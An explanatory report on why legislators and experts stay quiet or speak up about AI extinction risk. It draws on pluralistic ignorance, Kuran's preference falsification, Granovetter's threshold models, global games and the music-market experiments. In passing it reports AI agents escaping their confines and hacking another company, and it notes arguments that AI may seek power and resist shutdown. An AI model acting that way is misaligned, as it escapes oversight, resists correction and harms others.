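# How beliefs about other people's views shape public and elite attention to AI risk

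## The claim that attention to AI risk depends on what people think others think

A recurring claim about AI risk is that people take the danger seriously in public only as far as they expect others to do the same. Suppose a legislator privately fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but expects her colleagues to laugh if she says so. At a hearing, she asks about something else. Some of her colleagues have the same fear, but because nobody mentions extinction, they conclude that serious people don't discuss it.

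Some legislators do seem to worry about AI risk in private while staying silent in public. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans, describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that the real worry was AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares adds that members of Congress had praised his forthcoming book on the subject in private, but none would yet endorse it in public. He is a campaigner and names none of these politicians. He also acknowledges the objection that politicians often tell a dinner companion what he wants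 to hear. His account therefore makes it plausible that such legislators exist but doesn't show how many there are.

### AI risk, elites and attention

In this report, AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) uses the phrase in much the same way. Its single sentence, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians have many other worries about AI, which are easy to conflate with this one. At a House roundtable in 2026, for example, Rep. Dave Min raised a fear of unrest rather than extinction. According to an account his office published, he feared that AI's effects on people's districts would lead to a revolution in the country.

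Elites are people whose stated views have an unusually strong influence on policy, such as legislators, officials, senior scientists, executives and editors. They matter to the claim because they are visible. The psychologist Dale Miller, in his review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), notes that a group's most visible members have an outsized influence on how the group sees itself. For example, a committee chair's joke about killer robots contains no information about AI, but it gives everyone in the room an idea of what is safe to say there.

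Attention is the time and public effort that voters, the press or officials spend on an issue. Attention, private concern and support for a policy can each occur without the others. The legislator at the hearing is very concerned about the subject but gives it no attention. A senator could hold a hearing on extinction and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A lawmaker may also want tighter rules because of other harms, without ever having thought about extinction. Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), an account of her work for the campaign group ControlAI in the UK, says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough.

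Public records show only part of what legislators believe about AI risk. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger had one AI model search for every US legislator's statements on AI and another score them. About 20 members took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) seriously. For 151 members, the search found no substantial quotation about AI. The blogger calls the scores noisy, but the missing quotations are more interesting, because a legislator without one might have no opinion or might be terrified and keeping quiet. A commenter who works in politics made the same point about the members who do talk, saying that their statements, beliefs and votes are separate things.

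### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. "AI could kill us all" is a belief about AI, while "my colleagues think that idea is silly" is a second-order belief. A person can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Pluralistic ignorance is an error of this kind, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. Miller stresses that the members are confident in their mistaken view, rather than unsure where the group stands. His oldest example is Daniel Katz's survey of American students, published in 1931. Most white fraternity members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because those in favour of admission believed they were outnumbered.

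Preference falsification means publicly saying something other than what one privately thinks, to avoid expected social penalties. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran, whom Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes as defining a private preference as the one a person would express if there were no social pressure. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, described what may be an example. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Kuran's term fits if they do this to avoid looking like cranks, but fits less well if they are protecting a business.

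Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten legislators might each tell the same journalist in confidence that they worry about AI risk, and each might guess that most of the others had done the same, but none could count on the others to speak publicly. An open letter signed by all ten would make their concern common knowledge. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's statement says that concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice, and that the statement is meant partly to create common knowledge of how many experts take those risks seriously.

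A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false at first, that causes behaviour which makes it true. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes it as beginning with "a false definition of the situation" and gives the example of the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Each withdrawal makes the rumour more plausible to the next depositor and leaves less cash for everyone else, until the bank fails. The Oxford handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out that the story is a parable about a fictitious bank. Although the rumour was false when it started, the depositors at the back of the queue are right to want their money by the time they hear it.

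Merton cared more about a real case, in which white trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers, leaving many of them with little work except strikebreaking. He called the result a "reign of error" because people who held the original belief could answer doubters by pointing to the facts it had produced. The same could happen with AI risk. If everyone who worries about it keeps quiet for fear of ridicule, the first person to speak looks eccentric and is ridiculed, and the others feel they were right to keep quiet.

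The Overton window is the range of positions that politicians can voice at a given time without serious political damage. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. The standard example is Prohibition, which was once federal law but which virtually no American politician would propose today. A later account from the Mackinac Center says that politicians are bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". If the window depends on politicians' sense of what is popular, it consists partly of second-order beliefs, and it could be wider than politicians think.

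Confusing these terms leads to two serious mistakes. One is to assume that people in a silent group must be wrong about what the others think. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported in September that Republicans in Washington were scoffing at apocalyptic AI warnings as a money grab. A worried Republican who said nothing that month, expecting scorn, was right to expect it.

It is also a mistake to assume that a group in error must contain liars. Miller recounts the classic explanation of why crowds fail to help in emergencies: each bystander is alarmed, sees the others standing still, and concludes that they have judged the situation harmless, though nobody has said anything false. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's essay in New Scientist, describes a similar case. The researcher knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed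 that colleagues had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. The colleagues may have been sincerely unworried, in which case the researcher was right about what they thought but gave their opinion too much weight.

Publishing a count of private opinions can help end a silence about AI risk when people underestimate how many others in their group share their worry, but when the group really is hostile, it gives the worried minority a reason to stay quiet.

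### Four premises

The claim about AI risk needs four things to be true:

1. People hold back from speaking about AI risk when they expect dismissal.
2. Their expectations are partly wrong, or true only because everyone acts on them.
3. Open speech by some people changes what others expect.
4. Policy follows what people say openly more than what they privately believe.

Most of the testimony that people hold back on AI risk because of what others might think is second-hand. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Holly Elmore recalls starting the American branch of the protest group PauseAI about three years earlier. AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement, and that politicians would see acting on it as risky. This is good evidence of what the experts expected of politicians, but weaker evidence about the politicians themselves,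 who may have kept quiet because they had never heard the argument or were busy with local problems such as a hospital closing.

García Martínez describes a case in which such expectations may have been wrong. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to MPs and staffers, they told the group that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported it. Either the early advisers misjudged their colleagues or the colleagues later changed their minds, and the total doesn't show which. Soares takes the first view in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page that accompanies his book. He suggests that the issue may seem more niche and controversial than it is because no proper national conversation has taken place. Surveys have found a similar error on climate change, where people underestimate how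 much others care.

The other half of that premise, that an expectation can be true only because everyone acts on it, is harder to test because ordinary checks confirm the expectation. Someone who speaks up to see whether they will be ridiculed, for example, does get laughed at. Merton got round this problem in the union case by looking at places where unions had begun to admit Black workers. Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared there, which would not have happened if the original belief had been sound. The equivalent test for AI risk is whether the ridicule continues once a fair number of people have stopped acting as though it were certain.

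Merton is less encouraging about whether speech can change expectations. He agreed that the circle breaks when people give up the belief that started it, but he thought information campaigns seldom make them do so, and his own example of success was a change in who could join a union. Advocates of speaking out can answer that a colleague's public statement also makes it easier for the next person to speak, because that person will not be alone. Formal models can address how many people must speak before others will join them.

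The premise about policy draws support from the Mackinac Center, which holds that politicians back only what they believe will not hurt them at the polls. Politicians cannot take into account fears that voters and colleagues keep to themselves. But voicing those fears may not achieve much either. In September 2026 dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, but Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported little sign that any would become law. The premise must therefore be that open concern moves policy more than hidden concern does, though it may still move it very little. A government that restricted AI because of fears its officials never voiced would be evidence against this premise.

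### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that attention to AI risk follows the evidence about AI. On this account, people ignored the subject while AI was weak and took it up as the systems became impressive, and their beliefs about their colleagues' views made little difference. Some of the silence would then need no social explanation. *Facing AI extinction* reports that before the advances of 2012, its author did not expect human-level AI within a lifetime, which is a good reason not to raise the alarm.

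Even people who urge frank speech accept part of this. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that also hosts Soares's page on extinction, says that the major impediment is getting people to understand the threat, which depends more on evidence and argument than on courage. García Martínez credits some of her campaign's progress to harms that had become hard to ignore and to the visible pace of AI development.

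Evidence of AI risk and open speech about it tend to arrive together, so timing alone cannot show which one drew attention. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (2026), list what happened within several weeks that summer: AI agents escaped their confines and hacked another company, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for a slowdown, and Coxon resigned in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) dates the panic to when millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, which is news about what others believe. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the hacking incident had already rattled Washington.

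Some reports of other people's opinions are evidence about AI rather than social signals. If a legislator learns that the researchers building AI put the chance of extinction above 10%, she has reason to think the danger is greater, and the rival explanation can account for that report's effect on her. When she hears that a fellow legislator who knows no more about AI than she does is also worried, she learns little about the danger but a good deal about how colleagues would receive a speech on it.

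A change in what people say without a change in what they privately think would therefore help tell the explanations apart. If attention depends on expectations, legislators who learn that their colleagues would listen should speak up more, even though their own estimate of the danger hasn't changed. A public announcement of this news should also have more effect than telling each legislator privately, since only the announcement lets them know what the others have heard. If attention follows evidence, private concern should rise first and speech should rise with it, and news about colleagues should have little additional effect. Both explanations can also be true, with evidence increasing private worry for years and expectations affecting when people voice it.

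Experiments can vary what people expect others to think while holding the evidence fixed. Historical events seldom allow this, so the most useful ones are those in which attention and evidence moved in different directions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) notes that international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. AI had not become less capable in the meantime, which counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that attention follows the evidence. But the article welcomed the shift, arguing that scarce time and money should go to more urgent AI risks. Officials who agreed could have dropped the subject for that reason, without any fear of ridicule.

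## A model in which speaking up pays only if enough others do

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple account of how silence can sustain itself. Suppose ten legislators privately worry about AI risk, and each must decide whether to say so at the same hearing. A legislator who speaks gains 3 if at least four colleagues also speak, because together they get serious press coverage and perhaps a bill. If fewer do, she loses 2, mostly through ridicule, whereas staying silent always gives her 0.

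Her decision depends on p, the probability she assigns to enough others speaking up. Her expected gain from speaking is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, so she should speak only if p is above 0.4. At p = 0.5 she expects to gain 0.5, and at p = 0.3 she expects to lose 0.5.

If all ten stay silent, anyone who spoke alone would lose 2. If all ten speak, anyone who went silent would give up 3. Both outcomes are stable (economists call them Nash equilibria) because nobody can do better by changing course alone. All ten would prefer for everyone to speak. Yet they could remain silent even after an anonymous poll revealed that every one of them was worried, because speaking pays only if enough colleagues also speak, and colleagues who are worried may still stay silent.

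This game has strategic complementarity, meaning that each person benefits more from an action when more people take it. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development may be in a similar position. The game is also compatible with the rival explanation that attention follows evidence, because evidence can change what a legislator stands to gain or lose by speaking. If she gains G when enough others speak and loses L when too few do, speaking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that enough others will speak is at least L/(G + L). With G at 3 and L at 2, that threshold is 0.4. Alarming news about AI might raise G to 8, because voters now want action, and lower the threshold to 0.2. If the news instead made the subject less ridiculous and cut L to 1, the threshold would be 0.25. In either case, whether she speaks still depends on what she believes about her colleagues. Those beliefs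 would stop mattering only if the evidence were so strong that she would gain by speaking even alone.

### A hundred people in a square

The ten legislators all have the same payoffs and choose at the same time, but real people have different payoffs and can wait to see who goes first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), allows for both by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

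His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. An opinion survey would hardly distinguish the two crowds, but Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

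The same arithmetic applies if the 100 people are members of a legislature and the act is to mention extinction in a speech. Members can join in without changing their minds about AI, because in Granovetter's model it is enough that acting is safer when others do it too. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because they take them as evidence about what is true.

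An even spread of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If r(t) is the share of the crowd acting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the movement stops growing when F(r) = r. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is below about 12.2, the movement stops at around six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly all 100 people join. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the slightly wider spread adds the few people who were missing near the start of the chain.

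Chance alone can have the same effect. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where thresholds are evenly spread. In 37% of those crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14% one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter. If speech about AI risk works like this, one parliament could have a large group of outspoken members and another only one, even if the members of both privately believe the same things.

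Granovetter's collaborators ran simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. In the crowd that had stalled at one rioter, friendships seldom raised the total above five to ten. In the crowd where everyone had rioted, friendships usually prevented the full riot, and the most common result was a single rioter. Legislators also watch some colleagues more closely than others, so a long chain in which each speaker prompts the next may easily break before it reaches the whole legislature.

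### Sudden political change

Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) derived them from two pressures on a person who secretly opposes the government. Other people reward or punish her for the side she takes in public, and the rewards for taking a side grow with its support. She also feels discomfort from hiding her real views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, and this discomfort grows as her public position moves further from her real one. She publicly joins the opposition when she expects it to be large enough that the social penalty for joining no longer outweighs the relief of being honest.

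Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that both were misled because Iranians who wanted change had hidden their views from one another as well as from the police.

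In one of his worked examples, the government has unanimous public support and keeps it as long as people expect the opposition's share to be below 20%. A demonstration could push the expected share above 20%, as could news of how many people have only been pretending to support the government. The people who most dislike the government would then openly oppose it, and the growing opposition would draw in others until everyone had joined. In another example, unanimous support for the government is the only stable outcome, so even if such news briefly led people to expect a large opposition, they would soon find that they were mistaken.

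Kuran also concluded that growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot set one off by itself. For AI risk, this would mean that private worry could grow for years with no visible effect, the reverse of what the rival explanation predicts. His conclusion depends on an assumption in his examples that even the government's fiercest opponents would rather pretend to support it than oppose it alone. If a few of them valued honesty enough, greater discontent would lead them to speak out even if their expectations of others stayed the same. The assumption is too strong for AI risk, since some people have campaigned on it when very few others did.

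A more general problem is that Kuran's model leaves out any wish to change the outcome. He reasoned that one citizen barely affects whether a revolution succeeds, so she considers only what will happen to her. That assumption fits a demonstrator in Tehran better than a committee chair or a famous scientist, who may speak up because they could affect the outcome.

### How a little private doubt can select one outcome

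If silence and speech are both stable, a theory needs some way to predict which will occur. To find one, van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, dropped the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error. The 1993 proof covered two players with two choices each. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, set out a version in which a large crowd decides whether to invest, and this translates easily into a decision about whether to speak.

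Let θ be the strength of the case for speaking, including the evidence about AI, and let ℓ be the share of other people who speak, from 0 to 1. Speaking gives a person a net benefit of θ − 1 + ℓ, and silence gives 0. If θ is above 1, a person is better off speaking even if nobody else does. If θ is below 0, a person is better off silent even if everybody else speaks. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its exact value, everyone staying silent and everyone speaking are both stable outcomes.

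Now suppose each person has only a private reading of θ, equal to the true value plus a small random error, and speaks if the reading is above some cutoff k. For someone whose reading is exactly k, the best estimate of θ is k. She has no reason to think her error is larger or smaller than other people's, so she expects half of them to have readings above k and to speak. Speaking is therefore worth k − 1 + 1/2 to her. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so k − 1/2 = 0, and k = 1/2.

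That argument finds the only possible common cutoff, but it doesn't rule out a group that stays silent whatever its readings. Ruling that out starts with people whose readings are below 0, who stay silent whatever they expect of others. Someone with a reading of exactly 0 knows this, and expects at least half the group to have readings below hers. Speaking would be worth −1/2 to her at best, so she stays silent too, as does anyone with a reading slightly above 0. People with somewhat higher readings then have to take that silence into account. If the gap between two people's readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, the level below which silence is the only sensible choice rises from 0 to 0.12, then to 0.20, then to 0.26, and continues towards 0.5. Similarly, people with readings above 1 always speak, which gives people just below 1 enough company to speak, and repeating this reasoning lowers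 the level above which people always speak to 0.5. The only remaining pattern is that people speak if their readings are above 0.5 and stay silent if they are below it.

Few legislators reason like this. But Morris and Shin found that a simpler rule leads to the same choices. A legislator following it estimates θ, treats every possible share of speakers as equally likely, and picks the action with the higher average payoff. In the hearing with payoffs of 3 and −2, speaking is the better choice if the chance that enough colleagues also speak is above 0.4. If a speaker is safe once a share m of her colleagues join her, the rule puts that chance at 1 − m. With these payoffs, someone who has no idea what others will do should therefore speak if less than 60% of the group is needed for safety, and stay silent if more is needed.

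Whenever θ is above 0, the group would be better off if everyone spoke, but most people stay silent until θ reaches 1/2, even though nobody is irrational. The change around 1/2 is abrupt. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of people speak when θ is 0.45, and about 84% speak when it is 0.55.

This matters for any attempt to separate the effects of beliefs about others from the effects of evidence. A historian of that group would see the evidence improve modestly and then many people start speaking up. She could correctly say that the evidence caused this. But evidence of the same strength would have led people to speak up much earlier if they hadn't needed others to do so too.

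The single cutoff depends on information being mostly private. When everyone also sees a public signal, such as an open letter, they can use it to guess what others will do. Morris and Shin showed that if public information is precise enough compared with private information, more than one outcome becomes possible again. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* records the related objection that coordination usually takes place in settings that produce their own public information, such as market prices. In politics, polls, hearings and front pages provide it. Legislators also have more than two choices, since they can drop a hint or sign something vague instead of making a speech. Pauzner and co-authors extended the single-outcome result to games with many players and many actions, but found that the outcome can depend on fine details of people's errors. For these reasons, the cutoff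 of exactly 1/2 should not be read as a forecast for AI risk.

### Why a public signal counts for more than it tells people

John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and picks the faces she thinks others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

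Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, started from Keynes's example and built a model of people who want to be right but also want to be close to everyone else. In the case of AI risk, these people could be officials deciding how grave to call the risk in public. The true gravity is θ. All the officials see the same public signal of it, y, and each also has a private signal, x. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means a more reliable signal. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much an official cares about matching the others rather than being accurate.

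An official who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In the model's only equilibrium, officials instead give it a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − r))

and the private signal gets the rest. With α = β = 1 the two signals are equally reliable, so an accurate official would give each a weight of one half. With r = 0.5 the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If the public signal puts the gravity at 0.2 and an official's own information puts it at 0.8, her honest estimate is 0.5, but she says 0.4. With r = 0.9, the public signal would get 91% of the weight.

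Nobody wants to adjust once everyone gives the public signal a weight of two thirds. If the others give the public signal 2/3 and their private signals 1/3, an official who tries to predict their average statement should put 5/6 of the weight on the public signal and 1/6 on her own. She then averages that prediction with her honest estimate, which weights the two signals equally, and arrives at the same 2/3 and 1/3 as the others.

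If her private signal is as reliable about AI as the public one, it is still a worse guide to what her colleagues think, because they haven't seen it. The disadvantage grows with each further step of guessing what others believe. The public signal gets half the weight in her estimate of θ, three quarters in her estimate of what the others believe, and seven eighths in her estimate of what they think others believe.

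The mathematics is the same for reassurance as for alarm. Officials would give too much weight to a famous scientist's televised dismissal of AI risk, just as they would to a letter of warning, because both are public signals. A group with good private reasons for concern could therefore sound calm for a long time after one prominent person dismissed the risk.

Morris and Shin warned, on this basis, that errors in public information do outsized damage and that more public information can leave people worse off. The economist Lars Svensson replied that more public information does harm only in very special circumstances and that their result, properly read, favours openness. Their own formula supports him. Making the public signal more precise does harm only when α is smaller than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, which is never larger than β/8. For harm to occur, then, the public signal must be less than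 an eighth as precise as what each person privately knows. Most legislators know little about AI beyond what everyone has read, so this condition is unlikely to hold for them.

Advertising provides some indirect evidence for the effect. In their survey of global games, Morris and Shin describe Michael Chwe's work on Super Bowl advertisers, who pay an unusually high price per viewer. Chwe reasoned that Super Bowl viewers know millions of others have seen the same advertisement, and that this should matter more for a brand of computer or beer than for batteries. He found that the advertisers paying extra for large audiences were those selling products that people use together or want because others have them. The study is only suggestive, because he had to judge for himself which products belonged in that group.

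### Pluralistic ignorance in tight and loose cultures

In these models, people's private views either stay fixed or follow the facts. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a more recent model in which private attitudes, public behaviour and second-order beliefs all change, each at its own speed. A person can support a new norm in public, support the old one, or keep quiet. She chooses by weighing the practical benefit of the new norm, the downsides of expressing any view, the discomfort of contradicting her own attitude, and the pressure from what she thinks others believe.

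Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, that a scientist's support for speaking about AI risk is 0.8 and she believes her colleagues average −0.4. Her own attitude and the one she attributes to her colleagues each have a weight of 0.5. Expressing a view has a downside of 0.3 and no practical benefit. Speaking is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so she keeps quiet. If she learns that her colleagues are neutral on average, the −0.2 becomes zero and speaking is worth 0.1, so she speaks even though her own attitude is still 0.8.

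Gavrilets and his co-authors were most interested in how cultures differ. In a tight culture, norms are strict and people are penalized for deviating, while in a loose one people act more on their own values. The team simulated 10,000 people at various levels of tightness. Pluralistic ignorance rose to a sharp peak and soon faded in loose cultures, while in tight cultures it peaked lower and lasted longer. It could appear even when nobody lied or kept quiet, because people changed their own minds faster than they updated their beliefs about what everyone else thought.

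That finding means that a gap between what people think about AI risk and what they believe others think is not proof of fear. If private concern about AI has risen quickly, people's impressions of one another's views may be out of date. In the simulations, pluralistic ignorance eventually disappeared as beliefs caught up, but it could persist when people saw only their own part of a social network, as members of a party or a profession often do.

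Gavrilets and colleagues recommend explaining the benefits of change and publishing accurate polls in a loose culture, and making it safer to speak in a tight one, for example through anonymity or legal protection. A legislature with strict party discipline might count as tight, although the theory concerns whole societies and the simulations did not model legislators. The paper also contains no new data. Gavrilets and colleagues chose how tightness affects each part of the model on theoretical grounds, and they leave estimating the numbers from surveys or experiments to later work. The timescale also varies with the subject. By their estimate, 500 steps of the simulation could be 50 to 100 days for a habit like recycling, or 10 to 40 years for a subject that people encounter only every week or month.

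### Ownership, free-riding and the fit to AI risk

The model assumes that speaking alone is bad for a legislator. But being first can help a politician. Reporters may call her whenever the issue is in the news, and donors who care about it may learn her name. Gavrilets and colleagues mention in passing that controversial positions can attract devoted niche followings as well as a backlash. If a legislator who spoke alone gained 1 instead of losing 2, each of the ten would speak whatever she expected the others to do, and silence would no longer be a stable outcome. If they stayed silent anyway, the most obvious explanation would be that they weren't worried.

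The rewards probably differ from person to person. A member of Congress with a safe seat and an interest in technology policy may gain from going first, while a party leader may not. Granovetter's model allows for this by giving the first member a threshold of 0, but it doesn't determine whether the next person's threshold is 1 or 50. Unless they were only being polite, the members who praised Soares's book in private but wouldn't endorse it in public evidently didn't think ownership of the issue was worth the risk.

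Free-riding is a deeper problem for these models because it can reverse the incentive to speak up. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised* lists both free-riding and the fear of social disapproval among the things that stop people from acting on a shared interest. Suppose the ten legislators want a law that is worth 3 to each of them, that it passes if at least five of them campaign for it, and that campaigning takes 2 away from each campaigner's payoff. If the law passes, the silent legislators benefit from it just as much. A legislator should therefore campaign only if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that exactly four others will, which would make her the decisive fifth.

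In that game, it is still stable for everyone to stay silent, since one person campaigning alone achieves nothing. It is not stable for all ten to campaign, because any of them could stop and still get the law. The only other stable outcome is for exactly five people to campaign while the other five prefer to leave it to them. Each new campaigner gives others more reason to join until there are five, and less reason after that.

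Economists call actions strategic substitutes when one person's action makes another's less worthwhile. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves that a little private uncertainty can select a single outcome in this case too. Each player then has a different cutoff, and the order of the cutoffs depends on what each player stands to gain. If speaking up worked this way, a few people with the most at stake would speak, and the rest would wait for stronger evidence. The lesson about public signals also reverses, because Morris and Shin found in their 2002 paper that people who want to differ from one another give too much weight to their private information.

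Whether legislators become more or less willing to speak as others do probably depends on what they want from speaking. Fear of ridicule produces complementarity, because each legislator is safer when others speak too. Wanting results encourages free-riding, because a law or an international agreement benefits everyone, including those who took no risk for it. The same legislator can have both motives. She might refuse to be one of the first three to mention extinction because it is embarrassing, and see no need to be the fortieth because enough others already have. Granovetter noticed that such preferences don't fit his simple model, which assumes that once enough people have joined to make an action worthwhile, more people joining never makes it a bad idea. He compared them to choosing a restaurant, where an empty room is a bad sign and a full one means a long wait. In a group with these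 preferences, the number of people speaking may never settle, so attention could rise and fall with no change in the evidence.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because a model with two stable outcomes can fit almost any history. If nobody talks about AI risk, the group is in its silent state. If many people suddenly do, something tipped it out of that state, and if they later stop, something tipped it back. Kuran observed that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can construct an explanation that fits almost any theory of society. He was criticising other theories, but the same objection applies to his own, since hidden preferences can account for both the calm before a revolution and the revolution itself.

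Granovetter said his threshold model would in effect fail if most people's thresholds were either 0% or 100%, because what they did wouldn't depend on others. He used the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas at the same moment when a shower starts. They look coordinated, but they are all reacting to the rain. In the rival explanation, people who speak up about AI risk are similarly reacting to evidence about AI rather than to each other. Granovetter added that some people do look around before they open an umbrella. Politicians also tend to check what others are doing before they act.

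To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to estimate thresholds before the event and use them to predict what happens. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's circumstances related to her place in the order of adoption, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold method did worse than ordinary statistics when those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost exactly right. However, some of the circumstances couldn't have been measured until after the period had begun, so the method looks more successful than it was. In a comparable test for AI risk, a researcher would ask legislators in advance how many colleagues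 would have to mention extinction before they would do so themselves, and then record who speaks and in what order.

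## Experiments on false popularity that makes itself true

To measure how far a false belief about other people's opinions can make itself true, a researcher has to plant one and observe the effect. Researchers can't do this in a parliament, but sociologists have done it, or something close to it, with pop songs, petitions and crowdfunding projects. In these settings, thousands of strangers choose quickly, and the researcher controls what each of them sees of the others' choices.

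### Forty-eight songs in eight separate markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's appeal when participants couldn't copy each other, which they called its quality. The other participants also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided them at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

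In all eight worlds, popular songs got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than among people who chose independently. The worlds also differed by more than chance could explain. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by repeatedly splitting the independent group in two and comparing the halves. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which replaced a randomly ordered grid of songs with a single list that had the most downloaded song at the top.

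The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the data and found that in one world, a song with unremarkable results in the other seven beat the song that came first in all of those. Anyone who knew only that world would probably have explained the hit by its tune. We also have only one history of attention to AI risk, so it's easy to assume that the arguments people took up were the strongest and that the ones they ignored were weak.

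### Turning the chart upside down

The counts in those eight worlds were true. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran a similar market with 12,207 participants but showed some of them false counts. After a start-up period, they inverted the chart in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least, and so on. New downloads then accumulated normally. This comes close to a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

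For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because they spent their time on the songs at the top of the list, which were now the ones that the fewest people liked.

Van de Rijt is more optimistic about the same data. In all 20 pairs of songs where the inversion had put the less appealing song ahead, the better song got a larger share of the new downloads than its share of the displayed count, so the false lead was shrinking. The best song was at the greatest disadvantage, because visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the page to find it. Among the later half of participants, it got 99 downloads to the worst song's 58 in one world, and 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt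 counts both as recoveries, although the second is effectively a tie.

The two accounts can be reconciled because a song's rank depends on all the downloads credited to it so far. A song with a big false lead can therefore stay near the top for a long time, even while it loses ground with every new visitor. The experiment ended before anyone could see how many of the other songs would have recovered.

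### How a false lead shrinks

Van de Rijt's explanation is that when people can see what share of earlier choosers picked the worse of two options, that option keeps its lead only if at least the same share of newcomers pick it. If 95% of earlier choosers picked it and 70% of newcomers do, its lead shrinks, even though the crowd may have swayed many of the newcomers.

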